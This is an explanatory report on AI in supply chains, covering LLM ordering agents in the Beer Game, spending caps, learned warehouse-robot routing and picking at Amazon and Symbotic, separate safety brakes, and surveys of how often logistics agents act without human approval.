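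An advantage of this method is that it does not need a second model to predict future costs from every possible position. Those predictions are difficult here because each agent sees only its own part of the chain and the effects of an order appear weeks later.

Training used random demand whose average changed from game to game. The test used the standard game, in which demand rises once from 4 to 8, so the model could not have memorised the right orders. Across 30 test runs, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the average. No company ordered 100 cases or more in any week, although there was no spending limit.

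Long and colleagues conclude that much of the instability came from a lack of specialised training rather than from unavoidable randomness in language models. The evidence is strong for this model and this game, because the trained agents still produced text by random sampling but their orders hardly varied.

Companies in a real supply chain may not want to share their costs or data, so Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four companies, using only that company's costs. Some orders were still extreme, and the average cost was higher than with the untrained model.

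They attribute this to the lack of whole-chain cost information. But the successful training also scored each order by the company's own costs, and this worked better than using the whole chain's costs. The clearest difference is that the successful version trained a single model on experience from all four positions. Separate models probably each learned from fewer orders, while their neighbours kept changing their behaviour. A shared model may therefore matter more than a shared cost target, though training it still requires data or simulations covering the entire chain.

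In *InvEvolve* (2026), an LLM writes an inventory policy that people can inspect, instead of choosing every order itself. It develops the policy from 100 days of past data. Two runs may still produce different policies, but the company can test a policy before using it. A policy without random steps then gives the same order whenever the inputs are the same.

### What a spending cap achieves

Many companies can't retrain the model they use, because vendors such as OpenAI don't release the parameters of their main models. These companies can still use guardrails to limit what the model does. Long and colleagues, for example, capped each agent's total spending over the game at twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so each agent could in effect buy about 368.

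| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Untrained, with cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Post-trained on the whole chain | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The cap reduced the average cost by 22% and the worst by 45%. Relative to the average, costs varied about as much as they did with post-training, but the average was higher. This is probably because a cap prevents the largest mistakes without teaching the agent how much to order. Adding the cap to the post-trained model improved results only slightly.

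In the same paper, Long and colleagues report that a budget cap saved Qwen only 3% in the 20-week game, where the average cost fell from 728 to 708. The cap had far more cost to prevent in the longer game. Untrained Qwen's average was 728 over 20 weeks and 1,585 over 25, which suggests that the last five weeks cost more than the first 20 combined. A cap on total spending also takes effect late, because an agent must use up most of its budget before the cap stops an order.

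The figures are hard to compare for two other reasons. The paper describes the shorter game's limit only as a fixed budget, so it may have been tighter or looser. The shorter game's results also carry the doubtful Qwen label mentioned earlier.

Other models gained more from a cap in the 20-week game. GPT-5 mini's average cost fell by a quarter, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and Llama 4 Maverick's by 41%. Llama's results remained unpredictable, as their standard deviation fell only from 46% to 37% of the average.

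### Setting a cap that still allows large orders

The cap was easy to set in the experiment because the researchers knew how much customers would buy, but a planner has to estimate demand. If the cap is too high, it rarely has any effect. In Amar's game, a truck could carry five times average demand, and the size of the swings at the supplier still varied up to 17-fold between identical reruns. If the cap is too low, the company can't respond when it really needs more stock.

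Inventory researchers have studied limits on single orders for other reasons. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, use an order-up-to policy that never orders more than one period's average demand plus 1.645 standard deviations. For the coffee filters, with average sales of 40 cartons a day and a standard deviation of 10, the limit would be:

40 + 1.645 × 10 ≈ 56 cartons a day

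Such limits need not be expensive when demand is steady. *A 1.932 Guarantee for (r,Q) Policies in Continuous-Review Lost-Sales Inventory Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Xin that a policy of this type can keep costs within 7/3 of the lowest possible. The proof assumes that demand follows the same pattern in every period, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the cap is well chosen. The 7/3 figure is a worst-case bound, so typical results may be much better.

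The cap causes trouble when something unusual happens. Suppose a shipment of 140 cartons is lost. A planner would want to replace it at once, but the cap allows only 16 cartons a day beyond normal sales, so catching up takes nine days. A lasting change in demand causes even more trouble. In one of Baek and colleagues' test patterns, average demand triples from 100 to 300 units. With a standard deviation of 25 before the change, the cap starts at 141. If the program keeps recalculating the cap from all past demand, the cap takes about seven periods to reach 300. In a real shop it could take longer, because sales records miss the demand that goes unmet when shelves are empty.

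A limit on single orders can also miss the most typical mistake in the Beer Game. The retailer in the earlier example needed 12 extra cases once but ordered them three weeks in a row, making each order 20 cases instead of 8. A cap of 20 cases per order would have allowed all three orders.

A ceiling on the inventory position, which includes stock already on order, would work better here. After the retailer's first extra order, the position is 36 cases. With a ceiling of 36, the software would allow that order and block the two repeats. For the lost coffee filters, removing the lost cartons from the stock on order would lower the position by 140 and immediately make room for a replacement. These experiments did not test such a ceiling on LLM agents, but it targets the error many of them make.

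The ceiling itself still has to rise when the company has good reason to expect trouble. Half the expected loss, the buffer that worked best in the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues, gives an idea of how far. For the coffee filters, a 50% chance of a three-day port closure would justify:

0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 40 = 30 extra cartons

This would raise the target from 280 to 310. Joo and colleagues repeated the calculation in eight other settings, such as ones with a slower port recovery or higher costs for late deliveries. The best increase was always a quarter or half of the expected loss. It also had to be made at the right company. When every company added a buffer for the full expected loss, costs rose in all eight settings, because the retailer and the wholesaler took stock that the importer needed.

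An LLM could read the warning and pass on the probability, and ordinary software could calculate the higher ceiling. A planner would have to approve any order above that ceiling.

A less strict option is to show the agent the formula's order and let it make changes. Baek and colleagues tested this on 1,320 simulated ordering problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, the combination scored 0.538 on a profit-based scale, compared with 0.494 for the LLM alone and 0.445 for the capped formula alone. The LLM was good at noticing sudden changes in demand and lost shipments, but it sometimes mistook random variation for a real change. The scores measure average profit, so they don't show whether the agent would make the same changes in a second run.

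### Stronger models and a different business

Post-training gave the best results in these experiments, but Long and colleagues tried it on only one small model in one game, with a single change in demand. The worst of 30 runs is also only a rough guide to the risk, because an event that happens once in 200 runs would usually not appear in 30.

Joo and colleagues' four much newer models ordered steadily in normal weather, which is encouraging but only shows low variation within a game. Each model made each decision only once, so the experiment can't separate the models' inconsistency from differences in demand. Whenever a model faced an identical prompt on the same demand sequence, the researchers reused its recorded answer so that the runs with and without a storm warning couldn't drift apart by chance before the warning came.

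*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a larger test, in which 16 leading models ran the buying desk of a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days at a time, with 859 runs in all. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and none of the three beat it in every run.

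Here the usual mistake was ordering too little, rather than panic ordering. The nine models studied in detail bought 5% to 42% less produce than the fixed rule, and runs with smaller purchases tended to earn less. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. A spending cap would not correct this, but a minimum stock level might, although it could also lead to waste with perishable goods.

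Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with a method related to GRPO. They restored the simulated business to a morning late in an earlier run and let the model finish the 90 days four times. An attempt succeeded only if it ended properly and earned more than the original run. If only one of the four succeeded, it scored +3 and the others scored −1 each.

They used this crude pass-or-fail score because comparing profits in dollars worked less well. In dollars, a run that crashed counted as a $65,000 loss, which made the surviving runs look excellent, even those that had earned over $3,000 less than the original. By the fourth round of training with dollar profits, only 69% of runs finished properly, compared with 94% under the pass-or-fail score.

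The trained model behaved more consistently than the untrained one on a business it had not seen before. One of its tasks was to decide whether to protect regular customers from shortages by buying missing goods locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The untrained model withdrew this protection an average of 5.8 times per 90-day run, compared with once for the trained model. With training, runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12.

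The effect on profit was less clear. The average result improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. Both versions lost money overall. The trained model kept less than a day's stock on average, while deliveries took about 1.3 days, and it spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases. GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 on them and made a profit.

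## How much do warehouse robots decide for themselves?

When a customer orders coffee filters, software may control the machines that fetch them. It has to choose which robot goes to the shelf, what path the robot takes, and how a robotic arm grips the carton. People can write rules for each of these choices, or a model can learn from data how to make them.

Warehouse robots often decide very little for themselves. *DeepFleet* (2025), by Amazon's robotics researchers, describes warehouse floors where a central coordinator gives robots their jobs, so a robot that seems to be acting on its own is carrying out an assignment.

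### Choosing a robot for the job

The simplest written rule sends the nearest free robot. Suppose one robot is 20 metres from the shelf and another is 30 metres away, and both travel at 1 metre per second. The rule sends the nearer one, but if a traffic jam delays it by 25 seconds, it arrives after 45 seconds, while the other robot would have needed only 30.

The better robot for a task depends on traffic, which each assignment also changes. *Multi-Agent Target Assignment and Path Finding for Intelligent Warehouse* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to assign targets and find paths together. *CARVS* (2026) takes congestion into account in warehouses where people work among the robots.

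### Two robots at one aisle

Robot 1 might arrive at the north end of an aisle just as robot 2 arrives at the south end. The aisle is one robot wide and takes 10 seconds to cross. Under a fixed rule, the robot with the lower number goes first. A planning program finds robot 1's path as if the floor were empty, then finds a path for robot 2 that avoids robot 1. Robot 2 has to wait beside the opening for 10 seconds.

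Now suppose robot 2 is waiting in a busy cross-aisle, with three other robots stuck behind it. Nobody is behind robot 1. The total waiting time depends on who goes first:

robot 1 first = 4 robots × 10 seconds = 40 seconds

robot 2 first = 1 robot × 10 seconds = 10 seconds

A model that predicts congestion would let robot 2 go first. The planning program can stay the same, because only the order in which it handles the robots changes.

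Two robots can be put in order in two ways, ten robots in 3,628,800 ways, and 80 robots in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. No program can try every order for 80 robots, so it needs a good guess.

### Learning who goes first

Researchers at MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic trained a neural network to make that guess (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*). The network takes in each robot's shortest path to its next goals and produces a priority order. An ordinary planner then finds paths for the next 20 time steps. The robots carry out five of those steps before the process starts again.

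The network was trained with reinforcement learning in a simulated warehouse. Its reward was lower the farther the robots still had to travel, and much lower for every robot that stood still or had no feasible path. Training it for 120 robots took about four days on a single graphics processor.

The table shows average deliveries per robot over 800 time steps. WPPL is a hand-designed planner that won a robot routing competition in 2023. RH-PBS searches for a good priority order while it plans.

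| Simulated floor | Random orders | RH-PBS | WPPL | Learned orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style, 80 robots | 30.9 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 31.8 |
| Amazon-style, 120 robots | 21.7 | 3.4 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| Symbotic-style, 80 robots | 16.5 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| Symbotic-style, 120 robots | 8.2 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |

MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* reports a gain of about 25% over other methods. In the paper, that figure is the average gain over the same planner with random orders. The gain over WPPL was 7% to 13%, and RH-PBS outperformed the learned method on the Symbotic-style floor with 80 robots.

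Crowding also makes the learned method look better. On the Symbotic-style floor, 120 robots with learned orders made about 8% fewer deliveries in total than 80 robots did, so a sensible operator would not run that many. When Zheng and colleagues gave each method the fleet size and planning horizon that suited it best, the learned method beat the next-best method by 6% on the Amazon-style floor and 4% on the Symbotic-style one. That could still be worth having, since Zheng told MIT News that even 2% or 3% matters in a giant warehouse.

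The network beat random orders on four altered versions of the Symbotic-style floor not used in its training, including one with the inbound and outbound docks swapped. But all the floors were the same size, the simulated robots all moved in step, and the simulator assigned jobs at random. According to MIT News, the system is still far from real-world use. Symbotic funded the research.

### Predicting the traffic of a whole fleet

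Amazon had more than a million warehouse robots by mid-2025, and its DeepFleet models learn from records of the robots' movements. Amazon calls DeepFleet generative AI because each model learned to predict the fleet's next movements, as an LLM learns to predict text.

The researchers compared four model designs. The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting, from data on that robot, its 30 nearest neighbours and the floor around it. The robot-floor model gives every robot information about the entire floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a video in which each location is one pixel. The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of connected points that pass information to their neighbours.

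The test covered seven days on seven floors that the researchers had left out of the training data. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement at a time.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
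| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The congestion error concerns the share of travel time that robots lose to other robots:

delay = (actual time − time on an empty floor) / actual time

If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, delay accounts for 20% of the trip time. A prediction with a 3.4% error would put that share at about 19.3% or 20.7%, while one with a 186.6% error could put it at 57%.

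The models differed in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their designs. Still, the two models that concentrated on local interactions predicted positions best, despite being by far the smallest. A robot's next move probably depends mostly on what is near it.

Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%, which Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes as an estimate. The research paper, published shortly afterwards, reports only prediction errors, so it can't confirm the gain.

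DeepFleet predicts the jams that Amazon's existing traffic system would produce, because it learned from robots that followed that system. To reduce congestion, another program has to use these forecasts to reroute robots or delay jobs. The researchers list such uses as goals for later work.

### Choosing which package to grip

Amazon's Robin arm uses eight suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor and place them on mobile robots. It handles up to 6 million packages a day. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software chooses the next package and where to grip it.

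A neural network first outlines every package in a camera image. A written procedure then fits an ellipse inside each outline and looks up suitable positions for the suction cups. Amazon's engineers tried several rules for ranking the resulting options. Taking the largest visible package first tends to clear the pile, but smaller packages may be lying on the largest one. Taking the highest package first avoids some collisions, but part of it may be buried. Taking uncovered packages first works only if the software has correctly identified which packages lie on top of others.

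The learned alternative estimates each grip's chance of success from past attempts, using details such as the package's height, position and overlaps. In a live test with about 1.16 million picks per method, the best written ranking succeeded 92.3% of the time and the learned one 93.7%, which cut failures by almost a fifth. At 6 million picks a day, it would prevent about 86,000 failures each day.

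The test also included a compromise that combined the learned score with the old rule about uncovered packages. It succeeded 92.8% of the time, so most of the improvement was lost by keeping the rule.

### Vulcan and the crowded shelf

Putting an item away can be harder than picking it up. Amazon stores goods in fabric shelving units whose compartments hold a jumble of products behind elastic bands. Its Vulcan robot, which senses touch through force sensors, pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank and slides the new item in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and analyses 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

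A person checks each item for damage and feeds three robot stations. Each station can choose from up to 32 waiting items, up to 52 compartments and five ways of inserting an item, which gives up to 8,320 combinations before it rules out the impossible ones. Learned vision models estimate how much space lies behind the bands. Engineers wrote the five insertion methods, and the robot does not invent new ones.

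The system used for the 100,000 attempts ranked the combinations with written rules. It preferred the method with the best past success rate, then matched the largest item to the smallest space that would hold it. A newer version predicts each combination's chance of success and the time it will take. If the station has stowed N items in T seconds, the expected rate after one more attempt is:

P × (N + 1) / (T + time if it succeeds) + (1 − P) × N / (T + time if it fails)

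Here P is the chance of success. Suppose the only way left to stow an item is to push others aside, which succeeds two times in three, taking 14 seconds when it does and 20 when it fails. The alternative is to send the shelving unit away, which takes 6 seconds and stows nothing.

| Recent work | Expected hourly rate if it tries | Expected hourly rate if it sends the unit away |
|---|---|---|
| 80 items in 25 minutes | 191.6 | 191.2 |
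| 120 items in 25 minutes | 286.5 | 286.9 |

The slower station should try the difficult item, while the faster one should move on. The choice of when to take the risk follows from the predictions and the goal of stowing quickly, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

In a randomised test at one station, the learned predictions raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour, or 6%. But engineers have to collect new training data whenever they change how the robot moves.

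Of the 100,000 attempts with the written rules, 85.9% succeeded. In another 9.3%, the item did not go in but the robot kept hold of it and could try again later. The remaining 4.8% went wrong, usually because something fell on the floor. Simple insertions succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 67% when the robot had to push items aside.

In March 2025, the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. At the robots' speed, a 4.8% defect rate means a defect about every five minutes at each station. Inbound Logistics' *Enter* describes Vulcan as slightly faster than the average person, so Amazon may have improved it since then.

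Another version of Vulcan picks items for customers. According to Chain Store Age, it uses a camera to select the item and the best place to hold it, then to check that the suction cup has taken only that item. Amazon estimates that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of items Amazon stocks. The robot can also recognise an item it can't move and ask a person to step in.

### From images and words to movement

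*Amazon's newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* (Pressman, 2025) reports that engineers used generative AI to help Vulcan pick up items and work in tight spaces. But in the stowing system that Hudson and colleagues tested, the learned parts mostly interpreted images, and written procedures produced the movements.

They also tried a model that takes a photograph of a compartment and written descriptions of the products inside. The descriptions may help because a bag of clothes squashes more easily than a boxed game. The model learned from force-sensor records of how much room the robot had been able to make. In tests on past data, its typical error was 2.5 cm, compared with 4 cm for the written method. Amazon had not yet used it on the live robots.

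Vision-language-action models go further by producing the arm's next movements directly from camera images and an instruction, such as "put the tube in the left compartment". Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. Such a model needs no list of five insertion methods, so it could handle a situation its engineers never considered. But engineers may find it harder to work out why the model chose a bad grip.

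Varied training data is hard to get for any of these methods. Under its written rules, Vulcan nearly always puts the largest item in the tightest space, so its records contain few examples of other choices. Amazon therefore made the robot choose differently up to 5% of the time, accepting some extra failures to get more varied data.

### Giving Proteus an instruction

Amazon's mobile robot Proteus moves carts weighing up to about 400 kg. The current version works only in dock areas. In June 2026 Amazon showed a new version that can work throughout a site and takes instructions in everyday language. Amazon does not say whether employees will speak or type them.

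The employee decides what needs moving. The robot works out the priority, route and timing, according to Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics division. Priority may be the most important of these. If two employees each want their own cart moved first, the software has to choose, and one employee may wait without knowing why.

Understanding an instruction is also a separate task from steering. A language model could turn "take these carts to dock 4" into a job with a destination, and a conventional planner could do the rest. Amazon hasn't published enough detail to show whether Proteus works this way. Amazon says the original Proteus finds its way with sensors and a map of the building.

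The new Proteus is still in Amazon's labs, and the company plans to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026), it won't be tested on a live warehouse floor until then. Announcements are a poor guide to which robots will stay in use. For example, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a robot with several arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026.

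### Why the brakes stay separate

Even where a model has learned to choose the path or the grip, other software usually checks the result. Robin's learned ranking proposes a grip and a separate step checks it for collisions, as *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes. In the MIT and Symbotic system, a repair routine that is written rather than learned makes robots wait whenever their planned paths conflict. The routine is often needed. With 120 robots on the Symbotic-style floor, 97% of the learned orders left at least one robot without a feasible path.

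These checks mainly keep robots from hitting objects and one another. Protecting people requires more dependable measures. One is to keep people out, as Amazon does by running its older mobile robots in restricted areas. Another is to limit how hard a machine can push. The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026) notes that Amazon's STARK, which lifts heavy bins beside employees, uses an arm with limited force and power.

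Mobile robots that share space with people typically carry a laser scanner connected to the brakes. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is:

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.05 metres

The safety rule is then to brake whenever anything comes within that distance, plus a margin. To follow this rule, the robot doesn't need to recognise a person or predict where someone will walk. Engineers can test the rule at every speed and load, and certify it under machine safety standards.

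Engineers would find it much harder to establish the same confidence in a learned model. If a safety system may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours, they would need about three million hours without such a failure to be 95% confident that it meets the target. Amazon's million robots could together reach that total in three hours, but the test would expose employees to an unproven system. Simulation avoids that danger but may leave out the situation in which the model fails. Retraining would also produce a new model, and the old test results might no longer apply.

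A separate brake avoids this problem, because engineers can retrain the routing model every week without changing the brake. The brake also keeps working if the routing model makes a bad choice. Vulcan has a similar division between movement planning and protective stops. Hudson and colleagues plan the arm's movements to avoid triggering those stops.

Vulcan's sense of touch reduces the need for such stops but doesn't replace them. Aaron Parness, a director at Amazon, says that older industrial robots responded to unexpected contact either with an emergency stop or by smashing through. Vulcan can detect resistance and ease off. But it crushed some lightweight boxes because it gripped everything with the same force, which an engineer had fixed. A learned setting might have done better.

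A safety layer also can't ensure that a robot gets its work done. The repair routine in the MIT and Symbotic system prevents collisions but does not guarantee progress. If four robots form a loop and each needs the square occupied by the next, they can all wait indefinitely. MIT News reports that when congestion in a real warehouse gets bad enough, the company may have to shut the whole building down for hours while people resolve it.

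## Which decisions do companies leave to agents without approval?

Companies with AI agents in their warehouses most often let them move stock and correct records without approval, but are more careful about money and promises to customers. The most detailed figures come from a survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries, published in November 2026 by MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics (MIT CTL) and Mecalux, which sells warehouse systems.

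Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026) reports how often agents decide without a person's approval:

| Type of decision | Share of agentic use cases |
|---|---|
| Inventory movements | 51% |
| Data corrections | 42% |
| Customer-facing commitments | 22% |
| Financial decisions | 12% |

The most common form of oversight is human-on-the-loop.

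### What the percentages count

A use case is one job that a company has given to an agent, so these figures are shares of jobs, not of companies or decisions. An agent that moves three pallets a week can count as much as one that moves 3,000 a day.

The gap between stock and payment decisions may also look larger than it is. Suppose that of 100 agents, 85 deal with stock and 20 with payments, with a few doing both. If 51 of the 85 and 12 of the 20 act without approval, the results match the published figures, even though the share is 60% in both groups. Maritime Logistics Professional doesn't report how many agents handle each type of decision, so the 12% could partly mean that few warehouse agents handle payments.

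Software also made some stock decisions without approval long before anyone sold agents. When a WMS sends a worker to refill the coffee-filter shelf, nobody approves the task. If the vendor has since renamed that function an agent, a respondent could truthfully report using an autonomous agent that does what the old rule did. In 2025 the research firm Gartner warned about such relabelling, which it calls "agent washing", and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agents offered real ones.

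Some agents may need a person's help only because they have no connection to the system that would carry out the action. In the MIT survey, 40% of respondents named integration with older systems as the main obstacle to using more generative AI, and 54% said better links to the WMS and ERP would speed up adoption most.

Respondents described their own companies, and neither organiser is neutral. Mecalux sells products, and the MIT Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab worked with it to develop a simulator that recommends stock levels across several warehouses (MIT CTL, 2026). In the previous edition, MIT CTL's *State of AI in Warehousing Report*, nine out of ten organisations used AI or machine learning. But the lab and Mecalux had designed that sample to reflect companies with meaningful warehouse activity and technology adoption, and all of them had at least 100 employees. If the 2026 sample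 is similar, it provides little evidence about small warehouses.

Even among these companies, most agents are new. In the 2026 survey, 56% of organisations said they had deployed agentic AI on a large scale or fully integrated it, but about three-quarters of the applications had reached their current stage less than a year before. Respondents saw at least a moderate improvement in 81% of the agentic use cases they described in detail, but only 36% of those cases had significant gains that had been measured and documented. When respondents could estimate the gain, it was typically about 20% on the main target.

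Companies with comprehensive, actively enforced AI governance documented gains in 46% of their agentic use cases, compared with 23% at other companies. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for region, industry, budget and stage of deployment, but they caution that it doesn't prove governance caused the gains. Good governance includes measuring results, so these companies may simply document more of their gains.

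### One company, several survey answers

Other surveys give very different results. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), no company fully allowed AI to act autonomously, and every wholesaler and 90% of retailers limited agents to looking things up. Two other reports draw on surveys covering many industries. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without sign-off. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half of the 3,600 decision-makers surveyed said they had AI that could act independently.

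Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders about their AI strategies in November 2025. Only 17% were pursuing an immediate, transformational redesign of their processes. The other 83% were adding AI to particular tasks or scaling it up gradually.

These results can all be true at once. For example, a wholesaler might have nine agents that look up stock and shipments, and a tenth that moves stock between warehouses without approval.

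| Survey | What it measures | Result | The wholesaler's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorz | Whether agents may act without sign-off | 70% yes | Yes |
| PYMNTS | Whether the company fully allows autonomous action | None | No |
| Maritime Logistics Professional | Whether an agent moves stock without approval | 51% of use cases | Yes for one agent in ten |
| Gartner | Whether the company is redesigning its processes at once | 17% yes | No |

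The surveys also had different respondents. PYMNTS surveyed 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. If they were split evenly among wholesale, retail and construction, each group had 20 companies, and the 5% of retailers that let agents act with human approval were a single company. A technology executive may be describing company policy on new AI products, while a warehouse manager may count a WMS function as an agent even if head office has never considered it one.

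The wholesalers in the PYMNTS survey used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks it covered, more than the retailers or construction firms did. They were also the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their five-year goal.

Figures are higher when surveys count plans as well as current practice. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% said they let certain changes to live software go ahead based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. Company policy rarely changes that much in a month, so the drop probably reflects shifting plans or a different set of respondents.

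In the MIT survey's headline figure, 57% of organisations expected AI to "make or execute" over 25% of day-to-day warehouse decisions by itself in 2028. This figure has a similar problem, because "execute" can include carrying out decisions that a planner has already made. That is ordinary automation, and many warehouses may have passed 25% years ago.

S&P Global (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, most logistics professionals sensed they were already using AI agents, or dealing with them without seeing them, but weren't yet working differently.

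### Gartner's forecasts

In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of supply chain disruptions will be resolved without human intervention by 2031. Its announcement does not give the current share.

Whether the forecast comes true will also depend on what counts as a disruption, since trucks run late much more often than ports close. If a company has 90 late trucks and 10 port closures in a year, agents could fulfil the forecast by dealing with 60 of the late trucks and none of the closures.

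Gartner says companies should fully automate only low-risk decisions for now, because the technology is immature and there are gaps in the data. It also says they need plans for quick human intervention when an autonomous decision fails.

By September, Gartner sounded more confident about warehouses. *Top AI trends transforming warehousing* (Gibson, 2026) reports its view that AI and autonomy technologies are reaching operational maturity there, and *Gartner outlines four AI tiers in warehouse automation* (Daws, 2026) describes a shift from software trials to live use. This is compatible with Gartner's earlier, less confident view, because moving a pallet happens inside one building under one company's control, whereas dealing with a disruption often depends on suppliers and carriers. Gartner's survey report lists incomplete or unreliable data from trading partners among the main obstacles.

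Gartner (2026) forecasts that half of the new warehouses built in developed markets will be able to run without people by 2030. The forecast covers only new buildings, so even if it is right, most existing warehouses could stay as they are.

### Freight prices that nobody approves

C.H. Robinson, the largest freight broker in the United States, lets an agent send prices to customers without approval. A freight broker buys transport from trucking companies and sells it to companies with goods to ship. C.H. Robinson receives more than 10,000 emails a day asking for a price. Before it built the agent, an employee had to open each email, work out what the customer wanted and look up a price.

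In the new process described in C.H. Robinson's slides (2026), the account team first sets a pricing strategy based on the customer's goals. When the customer emails a request, the agent obtains a price and sends it back in about 32 seconds. The account team then gives feedback to improve later quotes. C.H. Robinson calls this last step "Human in the Loop", but the customer already has the price by then, so the team is on the loop under the definitions of oversight used elsewhere.

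In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*, Mike Neill, the company's chief technology officer, says the agent calls a separate pricing engine, which calculates a price from current market conditions. Microsoft's OptiGuide divides the work similarly. Because the language model doesn't set the price, C.H. Robinson's agent should be harder to talk into a discount than Anthropic's shopkeeper was. It could still misread the email and give the engine the wrong weight or date.

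If the agent quotes $1,500 for a load and the cheapest available truck costs $1,700, the broker either loses $200 or lets the customer down. One such loss hardly matters to a company that manages 37 million shipments a year, but a fault in the pricing engine could affect many loads. If the engine priced 1,000 accepted loads a day $50 too low, the company would lose $50,000 a day until somebody noticed.

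Waiting for a person can also leave customers without a quote. The company's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said in June 2026 that the agent answers every quote request, while people had answered only 60%, according to Fortune (2026). At 10,000 requests a day, people would have left 4,000 unanswered.

### Orders, appointments and missed pickups

C.H. Robinson's other agents do more routine work. C.H. Robinson (2025) reported in June that one agent was turning emails into 5,500 truckload orders a day and saving 600 hours of labour daily, or about six and a half minutes per order. FreightWaves adds that the agent chooses between booking a whole truck and booking space in a shared one. The company limits how freely its agents act when they build orders because it wants very few failures there.

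The appointments agent arranges more than 3,000 pickup and delivery times a day. An account team configures the model for each site, and the agent then chooses a time and requests it. The site presumably still has to accept, so someone outside the company could catch an impossible time.

When a carrier hasn't confirmed a pickup, another agent phones to ask whether it took place. If the answer is yes, the agent records the time. Otherwise, for example if the goods weren't ready, it works out the next step and can pass the case to an employee. C.H. Robinson first used these agents for small and medium-sized customers and later extended them to its other customers with shared-truck shipments.

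C.H. Robinson says unnecessary return trips after missed pickups have fallen by 42%. The company also analysed truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 (C.H. Robinson, 2026). When AI handled the orders and appointments, shipments got to market 11% faster on average, and on-time pickups improved by 7%.

These are the company's own figures, and it mentions no outside check. It reports statistically significant relationships, which don't show that the agents caused the improvement. Agents probably do best with clear emails and regular routes, and those shipments would tend to run smoothly with a person in charge too. When Amazon tested its ordering model, it avoided this problem by assigning products at random, and a broker could do the same with incoming emails.

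It is also hard to tell how quickly the company is handing over decisions. It reported more than 30 agents in June 2025 and hundreds in March 2026, but that number depends on what it counts as one agent. In October 2026 it extended the agents to global freight, where they cut quoting times from days to minutes, according to *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (The STAT Trade Times, 2026).

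### Phone calls, supplier contracts and conveyor faults

In November 2025, DHL's contract logistics division announced that phone and email agents from the start-up HappyRobot were scheduling appointments, following up with drivers and coordinating urgent warehouse work. If an agent books a truck for the wrong hour, staff can usually move the appointment, though the driver may lose half a day. The companies' published figures cover the volume of calls and emails, not how often the agents are right. MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously* reports DHL's more general view that AI is beginning to plan, decide and act across supply chains.

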